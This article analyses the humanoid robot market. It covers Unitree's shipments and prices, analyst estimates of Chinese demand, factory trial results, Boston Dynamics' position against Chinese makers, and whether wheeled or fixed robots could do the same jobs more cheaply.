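Chinese companies sell the most humanoids, but much of their market is outside industry. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025. Its small G1 went on sale in 2024 from $16,000, and its R1 in 2025 from $5,900. Building an Atlas is estimated to cost $130,000 or more. Most of Unitree's humanoids have gone to universities, other researchers and teachers, who need an affordable machine for experiments and can tolerate failures that would stop a production line.

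Alex Zhou, who founded the Chinese robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He thought at most a few thousand were really working and people had bought most of the others for entertainment. Zhou sells parts to this industry, so he has little reason to understate its success.

Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst who visited suppliers, expects Chinese shipments in 2026 to be roughly three times those of 2025. According to Nexithon Technologies, she attributes about 50 percent of demand to factories, 30 percent to government and private programs, and 20 percent to exhibitions and demonstrations. Her factory share looks high compared with Zhou's estimate, but the two may be compatible because they cover different years and a robot in a factory may be there for a trial or to collect training data.

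The Chinese government wants the country to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. This goal is for capacity and does not show how many robots customers are paying to use.

Some of the industrial results are good. In an eight-hour trial, PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. By the method used earlier for Atlas's picks, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the G2's error rate was below about 0.13 percent. That is much lower than Digit's reported 2 percent, but the trial covered one narrow job on one day. Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97 percent success and are estimated to pay for themselves in 18 months. Both examples suggest that humanoids, like other industrial robots, do best when their makers prepare them for a single task.

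### Has Boston Dynamics lost its lead in movement?

虎嗅网 argues that Chinese makers are quickly closing the gap in movement, long Boston Dynamics' greatest strength. Unitree's H1 can run fast and cross rough ground. The smaller G1 boxes, recovers from blows and gets up quickly, and a group of G1s performed martial arts in formation at the 2026 Spring Festival. The article also credits China's suppliers of motors, gears and batteries with letting companies there improve their robots quickly and cheaply.

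The claim is probably right about running and acrobatics. Reinforcement learning in simulation has made such movements much easier to develop, and any company can buy the chips and software for it. Unitree also has thousands of robots in laboratories, where researchers test new methods. Still, its performances are not a fair comparison with Atlas, because Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, so it needs less power to jump and does less damage when it falls.

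Strength matters more than speed in factory work. The G1's arms can carry only 2 or 3 kg, too little to pick up a car wheel, whereas Atlas can repeatedly lift 30 kg. Boston Dynamics therefore has an advantage in load capacity over the cheapest Chinese humanoids, though other companies also make full-sized robots for industry.

Boston Dynamics has not shown that Atlas is more reliable than rival robots. The company has years of experience with Spot, but it has not published a failure rate for Atlas, whereas Figure has completed 1,250 hours on a real production line. Pearl wrote that Boston Dynamics' January show made the company look like the "sane, stable alternative to Tesla", which describes its image well but doesn't show that its robot is more reliable.

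The company also has a captive customer in Hyundai, which can provide factories and data and can wait while Atlas improves. That helps, but Tesla also has its own car factories and still has not found much regular work for Optimus. 虎嗅网 says that orders within the group cannot prove the business works, and that outside customers will compare the robot's price, speed and need for help with those of workers and conventional machines.

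### Wheels and fixed machines

Neither of the best-documented jobs clearly needed a humanoid. Figure 02 walked more than 200 miles at BMW in about 1.2 million steps, or about 40 steps and 11 m per car. A two-armed robot on wheels could have covered the same short distance on a flat floor. If BMW delivered the parts in the same position each time, a fixed arm like the ones that did the welding could probably have loaded them. Digit's transfer from a mobile robot to a conveyor is also simple enough for a fixed arm.

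Replacing the legs with wheels would make a humanoid cheaper. If 12 of its 26 main actuators are in the legs, all 26 cost about the same, and together they make up 70 percent of the cost of parts, then the leg actuators account for roughly a third of that cost. The saving would be smaller because a wheeled base would need a few motors of its own. A wheeled robot would also stay upright if the power failed.

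Agility Robotics argues that fixed arms and mobile robots are each good at one specialized task, while a humanoid can switch between unrelated ones. At GXO, Digit has both loaded conveyors and stacked totes on the floor. The value of this flexibility depends on how often the work changes. For example, a fixed arm might cost $300,000 installed, and a humanoid $100,000 a year, the price in Agility's big order. The arm would cost far less if the job stayed the same for ten years. The humanoid would be cheaper if the job changed after two years and the company had to scrap the arm's installation, provided the humanoid worked as fast and could learn the new job without much expense.

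This argument favors a flexible robot, but not necessarily one with legs. A wheeled robot with two arms and the same AI could also learn new jobs. Legs are worth their extra cost mainly in cramped older plants. Legs also let a robot shift its feet to balance a heavy load, whereas a wheeled robot needs a broad or heavy base to avoid tipping over.

Customers are also spending money on robots that aren't humanoid. GXO will add self-driving pallet carriers, robot arms, camera systems and sorting machines at its main American sites from early 2027, 商傳媒 reported. Reflex, one of GXO's three humanoid suppliers, puts its robot's upper body on a wheeled base. DHL agreed to take more than 1,000 additional units of Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which has one arm and moves on wheels. That is far more than the number of Digits known to be working for customers.
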